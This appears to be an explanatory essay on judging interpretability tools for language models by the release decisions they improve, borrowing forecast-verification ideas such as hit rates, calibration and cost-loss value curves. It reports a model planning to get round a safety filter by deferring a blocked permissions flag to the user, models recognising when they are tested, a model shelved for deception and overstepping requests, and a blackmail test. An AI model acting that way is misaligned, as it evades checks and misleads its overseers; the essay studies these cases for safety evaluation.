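# Explanation Quality and Decision Value: Judging Interpretability by the Safety Decisions It Improves

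## Background: explanations of AI models and the decisions they inform

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model, as distinct from what the model writes or does. The term "interpretability output" covers the scores, lists of features and plain-English sentences that interpretability tools produce. Developers of large language models now collect these outputs while testing a new model and cite some of them in the documents they publish at release. An output can describe the model correctly without changing anyone's decision, and a rough or even partly wrong output can point a developer to a problem that nobody had noticed. Weather forecasts have the same gap between accuracy and usefulness, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from meteorologists.

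Anthropic's November 2026 release of one underlying model in two forms illustrates the gap. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. During testing, an automated investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of the model's behaviour in audits. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was internally treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readouts linked this recognition to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

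Someone deciding on the release would have to ask whether that figure is right and whether it should change the decision. It may be wrong because the tools misread the model's internal state or because the judge scored the readings badly. Even if it is accurate, it is hard to act on without an estimate of how recognising a test alters the model's behaviour. The model may behave better in a recognised test than it would in use, in which case good audit results mean less than they appear to, or it may behave the same way regardless, in which case the 43% should not affect the decision. In the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

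### What the tools report

A language model turns input text into output text by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. Activations carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next, but nobody can read them unaided.

The simplest of the four main tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to tell from a model's activations whether some property is present, and which outputs a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early probes for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length; a safety team might train one to detect deception instead. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, since a model can contain information that it never uses.

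A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a weighted combination of entries from a dictionary it learns in training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the entries are labeled only afterward, by inspection, so an auditor sees a list of active features with labels such as "strategic manipulation".

The other two tools produce ordinary prose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers an English question about activations placed in its prompt. A natural-language autoencoder works without a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.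 *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that nothing in this training explicitly rewards the text for being faithful or even interpretable, but reports that the text became more informative as training went on.

Developers want such readings because a model's own words can leave things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude takes destructive steps, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The autoencoder's text contained signs that the model thought it was being tested 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it thought so. In real conversations, from users who had agreed to the use of their data, the figure was below 1%. The difference is some evidence that the readings reflect the model's recognition of a test, but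 it is not conclusive, because staged tests also differ from real conversations in content, and the tool might be picking up the artificial style of the text instead.

Two tools can also give different impressions of the same episode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes a coding session in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to get round it by having the user add the setting at launch. As it wrote out the plan, sparse-autoencoder features for evasion and secrecy were active. The verbaliser's text from the moment of the block, "deferring the flag to the user is the right call," sounded much more innocent. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was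 wrong. An auditor with only the feature list could easily have concluded that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

The text an autoencoder produces is not always true. In one case, it mentioned phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" in a passage that contained no such phrases. Anthropic therefore reads these texts for recurring themes, gives little weight to single claims, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

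### Three kinds of goodness

A weather forecast, a test result and an interpretability output are all signals, meaning information a decision-maker sees before acting. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated three things people can mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between forecasters' judgements and the forecasts they issue. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers gain by using the forecasts.

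A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's private judgement. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60%, to save people from a soaking, fails this test. An interpretability tool has no private judgement, so consistency applies more naturally to the people who read its output and pass it on. An analyst who doubts a striking sentence from an autoencoder but reports it to the release team as a firm finding is inconsistent in the same way. Outsiders can seldom check for this. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) could not assess the consistency of the forecasts they studied because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. Readers of a developer's published safety documents have much the same problem.

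The quality of a weather forecast can be measured by comparing it with a thermometer reading. Across 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City, the local forecast office was off by 2.80°F on average, and the best of the computer-generated forecasts by 3.04°F. The quality of an explanation is how well it matches what the model's activations encode. The analogy with weather is weakest here, because there is no equivalent measurement to compare the explanation with. When Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, it acknowledged that the text can't be checked directly against an activation because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Successfully reconstructing the activation from the text serves as a substitute for that check.

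The forecast office's quarter-degree improvement does not show that its forecasts became more valuable to users. Brooks and Doswell had not studied the users, but they assumed that a few degrees make no difference to many of them in most cases. They noted exceptions, such as a traveller who cares a great deal about a small change near freezing when rain or snow is expected, or a power company that can save tens of thousands of dollars from a slightly better prediction of demand. The same improvement in quality can therefore be worth nothing to one person and a lot to another, and we can't determine which by comparing forecasts with temperatures alone.

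*Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, gives an example of each kind of mismatch. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, since everyone already expected them. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it may be very useful to a forecaster writing the public forecast.

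An accurate explanation of a model doesn't always help people make decisions. For example, a probe might correctly find that a chatbot represents French while translating from French, but that would probably not change any decision. An explanation with some errors can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no obvious reason, and natural-language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers only needed the autoencoders' text to direct them to the right area, so one or two invented details would have done little harm.

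The three kinds of goodness affect one another. Murphy showed by example that a lapse in consistency affects both quality and value. He also reported that value does not always rise with quality, particularly when people treat quality, which has several aspects, as a single quantity. Something similar may happen in interpretability. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that every measure improves early in training, but that training these autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

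### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring the quality of a yes-or-no signal starts with counting four outcomes. A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted and that happened, while a false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen. A miss is an event that happened but that the forecaster did not predict, and a correct negative is a day when the forecaster predicted no event and none happened. *Forecast verification* illustrates the four outcomes with an invented year of rain forecasts.

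| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The base rate, o, is the probability of the event before anyone sees the forecast, here 105/365, or 0.29. The hit rate, H, is the share of rainy days on which the forecaster predicted rain, here 82/105, or 0.78. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of dry days on which the forecaster predicted rain, here 38/260, or 0.15. In a release decision, the event is a harmful condition, such as a hidden tendency to deceive users. H is then the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, and F is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

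People often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of rain forecasts that turned out wrong (38/120, or 0.32). The difference matters most for rare events. In an invented example, a tool with the same H and F as the rain forecaster examines 1,000 models, 20 of which have the harmful condition. It flags about 16 of those 20, along with about 143 of the 980 harmless models. Roughly nine in ten flags are false, even though H and F are unchanged. The percentage of correct verdicts is also misleading, since a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of these models.

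Filling in such a table for an AI model is harder than filling one in for rain. Most interpretability outputs become a yes or a no only when somebody sets a threshold. While monitoring the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a transcript when the peak activation of a chosen feature fell in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A lower threshold would have raised both H and F, by flagging more of the worrying episodes and more of the innocent ones. The table also depends on what is counted. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of transcripts, and no simple rule turns it into a probability that the model as a whole is unsafe to release. Finally, a flaw can stay hidden long after release, whereas everyone knows by evening whether it rained. To get round this, researchers test their tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

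### The choices in a release decision

A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, restrict it, delay it or retrain it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which the company had seen in capability tests rather than in the model's activations. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model had also been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

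Some of these decisions come well before the public launch. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of the kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, because it worried about damage to its own systems. An explanation that arrives after the review ends can't inform that decision, however accurate it is, though it may still help with the next one.

Any of the options can turn out to be a mistake, but some mistakes are worse than others. When a developer holds back a harmless model, people lose whatever it would have done for them, although a delayed model can still be released later. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra promised a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. Restricting a model causes a smaller loss of the same kind. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable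 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its filters would continue to block some benign requests because it had chosen a wider safety margin. When a developer releases a harmful model, much of the loss may fall on people who had no say in the decision, and some of it may be permanent.

Unpredicted fog is so costly to airports that forecasters can be justified in predicting it too often and accepting many false alarms, even though scores based on squared errors penalise such forecasts harshly. A developer who fears harm far more than delay similarly has reason to want a high hit rate, even if the false alarm rate is also high. Another developer might see delay as nearly as bad as harm, for instance because the model would help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, and would want fewer false alarms from the same tool. Meteorologists express this balance as the cost of protection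 divided by the loss it would prevent. The value of a given H and F depends on both this ratio and the base rate.

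## What it means for an explanation to be good

Researchers have no ground truth against which to check explanations of AI models, so they use several indirect measures, which often disagree. Five of them are relevant to safety decisions. Reconstruction is how closely someone can rebuild the activation from the explanation. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly describes what the activation does inside the model. Counterfactual simulatability is how much the explanation helps people predict what the model would do with a different input. Detection accuracy is how well a tool separates cases with some property from cases without it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

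Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a good test case. Researchers have tested them on the first four measures, and their inventors have explained why they can't claim that the autoencoders satisfy the fifth.

### Reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbaliser a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and insert the activation into that prompt where a word would normally go. The verbaliser responds with four or five snippets of text. The second copy of the model, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a final learned step converts its own internal state into a guess at the original activation. The two copies train together to minimise the loss

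L = E[ ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² ]

where h is the original activation, z is the text, ĥ(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the text, and E is the average over many activations and texts. A loss is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average.

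Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short passages and writes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each one, and both copies learn from these guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to better reconstructions and penalises it for drifting too far from its initial writing style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

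Even an FVE of 1 would show only that the text carries enough information to rebuild the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The score would not change, but a person reading the text would draw the opposite conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French, and the score fell only slightly. Those checks would expose a code that depends on exact wording, but a consistent swap of meanings could survive translation.

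An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, suggests that the score depends little on truth. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an autoencoder that started normally. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, meaning true of the passage, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. One possible reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last words of each passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each description about those last words scored 0.67.

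### Faithfulness

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Suppose an explanation lists the apologetic words that a state responds to, then says that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the score might hardly change even if the claim about the decision were false.

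Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by altering the model's internal state and watching the output. In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

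Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with their autoencoder. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, and the verbaliser's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the text named something that influences the rhyme, but it doesn't support the explanation's other sentences, including the invented line about a white jacket.

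A perfectly faithful explanation could describe one step in a computation and omit a more important one, especially since each of these autoencoders takes its input from a single layer. Barez and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate dimension. They do the same for stability, meaning that a finding holds under changes such as a new random seed or reworded input, and for whether people can understand and use the explanation.

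### Confabulation

Confabulation means producing fluent but false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder produced the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. As is usual, the explanation identified the right subject but included an invented detail. According to Zhang and Turner's account of Anthropic's figures, 64% of this autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words.

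Reconstruction helps only a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered specific claims in the explanations from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found that only about 2% of them noticeably affected the reconstruction. The real share is probably higher, because the method has low sensitivity. The reconstruction score held up when the whole explanation was paraphrased but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the explanation's gist.

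An explanation full of errors can still carry a lot of information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations. Yet a judge model that saw only the explanations could identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, 79% to 86% of the time. In an example from another autoencoder, the passage gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about a real name, but the three names it gave were wrong.

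The percentages of unsupported claims probably overstate how many claims are false. A correct claim about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported, because the source text stops before that point.

More training does not seem to fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose along with reconstruction, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Zhang and Turner found that plausibility fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. These figures all concern claims about the text the model was reading, because anyone can check those. Claims about what the model intends or believes might be more or less reliable, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

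### Predicting behaviour on altered inputs

Someone deciding whether to release a model may care less about an activation than about what the model will do in untested situations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by how well they support such predictions. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation is that the names misled it. If so, renaming the inputs a and b should remove the error, and after that change the model made it in only 1 of 30 attempts.

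To apply this test at scale, the researchers collected thousands of proposed edits and measured what each one did. A predictor, which is another language model, reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that an edit will change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit shifted the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it shifted it by 15 or less. Barez and colleagues write the benefit to a human reader as a subtraction:

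explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because a good predictor can often guess the answer from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three tools that read activations, including natural-language autoencoders.

Even perfect predictions would not reveal how the model works inside, because a person who had watched it for long enough might predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its activations. The test also covers only the edits somebody thought to try, and it needs an edit that isolates the suspected cause. It is hard to think of a prompt change that would remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing anything else. Where a clean edit does exist, a developer can run it directly, so a high score is useful mainly as a sign that the tool might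 also work where no such edit is available.

### Detection accuracy

A detector's hit rate and false alarm rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

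*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applies the idea to a harder task than spotting a topic. A language model acting as the monitor read the explanation of one activation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included eight false ones, each with one or two altered claims. The score is the increase in AUC over guessing without the explanation, as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if the monitor's AUC is 0.56 with an explanation of some other conversation and 0.615 with the right one, the explanation has closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect AUC.

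That was the actual result for Qwen2.5-7B, and the figure for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, was about 25%. Monitors that instead read the transcript closed 92% to 100%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a single activation near the end of a conversation doesn't necessarily contain every detail of it.

A second experiment concerned whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript could not settle. A simple linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, while the autoencoders' text never mentioned the hint, so the probe was clearly the better detector here. However, an autoencoder can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, which a probe cannot do because it finds only what somebody has trained it to find.

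Even a probe with an AUC of 1 might be detecting information that the model never uses. Researchers can test this by removing from the activation the direction that the probe relies on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. According to Barez and colleagues, a change suggests that the information mattered, but a lack of change is inconclusive because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

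### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built a detector of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They chose 50 random tokens (words or fragments of words) from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grader model decide whether each explanation referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if the grader decided that at least one explanation did.

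Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. This is good evidence that the grader grades explanations as a person would, but it isn't evidence that the explanations describe the model correctly.

To compare the evaluations with ordinary use, the team ran the detector on 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. The detector flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But 50 transcripts are too few to estimate the noise floor precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation might not differ from the rate in ordinary coding work.

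Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the team changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was higher on evaluations than on real conversations.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a vector to the model's activations, computed from the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, pushing towards awareness raised the measure and pushing away lowered it.
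- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed level on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state that tracked only artificial style would have changed in the same way. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, because style changed in both. It is weaker against the steering, because the vector came from prompts chosen to differ in whether they announced a test. Still, steering might have put the vocabulary of testing into the explanations without changing any belief. The measure very likely tracks something connected with tests, but we don't know whether that is a belief.

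### Calibration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure is directional. They give no evidence that it is calibrated, and warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The number depends partly on their arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens. Suppose each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely flagging the transcript. Sampling 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 200 would flag about 18%, with no change in the model.

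The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's written remarks, probably because the 50 tokens explained, out of several thousand, often didn't include the relevant passage. However, even the explanations of tokens next to those remarks showed no sign of awareness.

A directional measure can show a team whether rewriting a test to make it more realistic helped, but it isn't enough for a decision-maker who will act only above a certain probability. A developer might plan to rebuild a set of tests if the chance that the model had recognized them as tests were above 30%. If the reading rises from 10% to 20%, the chance has probably gone up, but the developer still can't tell whether to act, because the actual chance could have been above 30% all along or could still be far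 below it.

A good AUC doesn't solve this. In one conversation, a true account might score 0.9 and a false one 0.8, while in another the true account scores 0.4 and the false one 0.3. The true account ranks higher both times, but no single threshold accepts both true accounts and rejects both false ones. The AUC in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares accounts only within the same conversation, and the paper leaves calibration to future work.

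Meteorologists can correct badly calibrated forecasts from the record. If it rained on only half the days given a 70% chance, they can relabel those forecasts as 50%. No such record exists of what models believe. Researchers could compile one from model organisms with known flaws, but a correction based on it might not hold for a model whose flaws arose by accident.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether a signal can distinguish one case from another. In the year of rain forecasts with a base rate of 0.29, a forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every day would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

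### When the measures disagree

Improving one kind of quality can damage another. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims near the end of an autoencoder's training. Checkable claims became more accurate, but the autoencoder's text was less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the model's activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

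How autoencoders rank also depends on the measure. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests of how informative its text was. Lek and colleagues' results for the four released autoencoders show larger reversals. The first three columns of figures give a judge model's percentage scores when it used the explanations to classify the source text, pick the correct continuation from ten options, and predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. In the last column, lower is better.

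| Model under study | Source text | Continuation | Behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

The Llama autoencoder was the best of the four for picking the continuation and the worst, by more than 17 points, for predicting behaviour. The Qwen autoencoder had the most unsupported claims but was far better than the Llama one at predicting behaviour. Each autoencoder reads a different model, so some of these differences may come from the models rather than the tools. Even so, no single ranking covers every dimension of quality. A safety team that chose by the continuation score would have picked the autoencoder that helped least in predicting when the model would refuse.

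## The cost-loss model and the economic value curve

Carrying an umbrella is so little trouble that even a small chance of rain justifies it. A builder who has to stop work to cover an open roof needs a higher chance of rain to justify doing so. The cost-loss model reduces such choices to two numbers, C and L. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes. Going without it costs nothing if the weather stays fine and L if it doesn't.

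| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

The choice depends only on the cost-loss ratio, α = C/L. For a builder who can pay $100 to cover the roof or risk losing $500 to rain, α is 0.2. If C were larger than L, nobody would buy protection, so α runs from 0 to 1. C and L don't have to be amounts of money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. L then includes human suffering, which they have to assume someone could, in principle, put a number on.

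### When to protect

Let p be the probability of the event, given everything the person knows. Protecting costs C for certain. Not protecting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when

C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L = α

The builder should cover the roof whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A neighbour whose loss would be only twice the cost of protection should cover theirs only when the chance is above 50%. If the forecast is 30%, the builder should cover the roof and the neighbour should not.

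The p in this rule is the actual frequency of the event after forecasts of that kind, not the announced probability. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015) derive this more general form in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*. In the earlier example, forecasts of 70% come true only half the time. Someone with α = 0.6 who trusts the 70% will protect on those days and lose money by doing so, since 50% is below 60%. The builder with α = 0.2 would protect at either probability, so the error costs the builder nothing. Miscalibration harms a user only when the announced probability and the actual frequency fall on opposite sides of that user's threshold.

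### A century of cost-loss ratios

The ratio goes back at least to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. According to Liljas and Murphy (1994), in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, Ångström's papers of 1919 and 1922 characterised forecast users by the cost of protection relative to the value at risk, and gave formulas for the economic value of weather warnings. Thompson and Brier showed in 1955 that protecting whenever p exceeds C/L minimises long-run expense.

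Murphy's 1966 paper tied the model to the Brier skill score, a standard measure of forecast quality that compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who forecasts the base rate every day. If users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score equals the total that the forecasts save them as a share of what perfect forecasts would save. The score is a fair summary of value for such users, but real users' ratios are probably not spread evenly. Murphy's 1977 paper compared what base rates, yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts are worth to users with different ratios.

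*Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972), a NASA-funded study, had already plotted users' expenses against the cost-loss ratio for rain forecasts in Boston and cloud-ceiling forecasts in San Francisco. The expense of following yes-or-no forecasts formed a straight line, because every user faces the same numbers of hits, false alarms and misses. In the Boston data, acting on probabilities, with each user applying their own threshold, was cheaper for most ratios.

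The modern version plots savings instead of expenses. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied it to the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and Zhu and colleagues published similar curves in 2002. An ensemble is a set of slightly different runs of a weather model, and the share of runs that predict rain serves as the probability of rain. The measure is now common in research on AI weather models. Two papers that describe such models, *GenCast* (2023) and *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), use it to judge whether forecasts of extreme weather would help people decide when to prepare.

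### Deriving the value of a signal

Relative economic value, V, places a signal on a scale between two benchmarks. A value of 1 matches what Palmer and Richardson call an oracle, which is always right, and a value of 0 matches someone who knows only the base rate.

We can calculate V for the builder from the invented year of rain forecasts, which had 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. Covering the roof on all 365 days costs $36,500. Never covering it costs $500 on each of the 105 rainy days, or $52,500, so a builder who knows only the base rate covers it every day. With perfect forecasts, the builder would cover it only on the 105 rainy days, for $10,500. A builder who follows the actual forecasts spends $12,000 covering the roof on 120 days and loses $11,500 to the 23 misses, for a total of $23,500. Compared with covering the roof every day, the actual forecasts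 save $13,000 and perfect forecasts would save $26,000, so V is 0.5.

The general formula comes from the same steps with symbols in place of the counts. It is simplest to work out the average expense per occasion and divide everything by L, so that protecting costs α and an unprotected event costs 1. Always protecting then costs α, and never protecting costs o, the base rate. The expense of following base rates alone is the smaller of the two:

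E_base = min(α, o)

A perfect signal leads to protection only when the event is coming, which happens on a share o of occasions:

E_perfect = oα

An actual signal leads to protection on the hits, which are a share Ho of all occasions, and on the false alarms, a share F(1 − o). Each of these costs α. The misses, a share (1 − H)o, cost 1 each:

E_signal = α[Ho + F(1 − o)] + (1 − H)o

V is the saving from the actual signal divided by the saving from a perfect one:

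V = (E_base − E_signal) / (E_base − E_perfect)

V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson emphasizes that V depends on several quantities. H and F describe the signal, o describes the event, and α describes the user, so no single score for the signal can determine V. V is also only a share of what perfect information would save, so a high V can correspond to a trivial amount of money if that saving is small.

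### Who benefits

For a given tool and event, H, F and o are fixed, and V changes only with α. The graph of V against α is the value curve. It peaks where α equals o. With o in place of α, the top of the fraction becomes o(1 − o)(H − F) and the bottom becomes o(1 − o), leaving

V = H − F

In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article about ECMWF's ensemble, Richardson explains that the peak falls at α = o because always protecting and never protecting cost the same there, so the base rate favours neither policy and a signal can add the most. Towards either end of the scale, one of the two fixed policies becomes very cheap, and even occasional forecast errors cost more than the policy does.

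The curve reaches zero at two points, and the decision rule gives both of them. Someone with α below o protects by default. A signal can help this person only by showing when protection is unnecessary, and "no alarm" shows that only if the probability of harm after no alarm is below α. Someone with α above o leaves things unprotected by default, and needs the probability of harm after an alarm to be above α. V is therefore positive only when

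P(harm | no alarm) < α < P(harm | alarm)

The same condition follows from the formula. For α below o, setting E_signal < α and rearranging gives α > (1 − H)o / [(1 − H)o + (1 − F)(1 − o)], which is P(harm | no alarm). For α above o, setting E_signal < o gives α < Ho / [Ho + F(1 − o)], which is P(harm | alarm). In the year of rain forecasts, it rained after 23 of the 245 forecasts of no rain and 82 of the 120 forecasts of rain. Anyone with a ratio between 0.09 and 0.68 gains from those forecasts, by at most 0.63.

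The two sides of the curve respond to different errors, which is easier to see if the formula is split at the peak:

For α ≤ o: V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − α)/α]

For α ≥ o: V = H − F × [(1 − o)/o] × [α/(1 − α)]

In the upper line, the coefficient of the miss rate, 1 − H, grows without limit as α approaches 0. This is why airports, for which unpredicted fog is costly, can tolerate many false alarms. In the lower line, the coefficient of the false alarm rate, F, grows without limit as α approaches 1.

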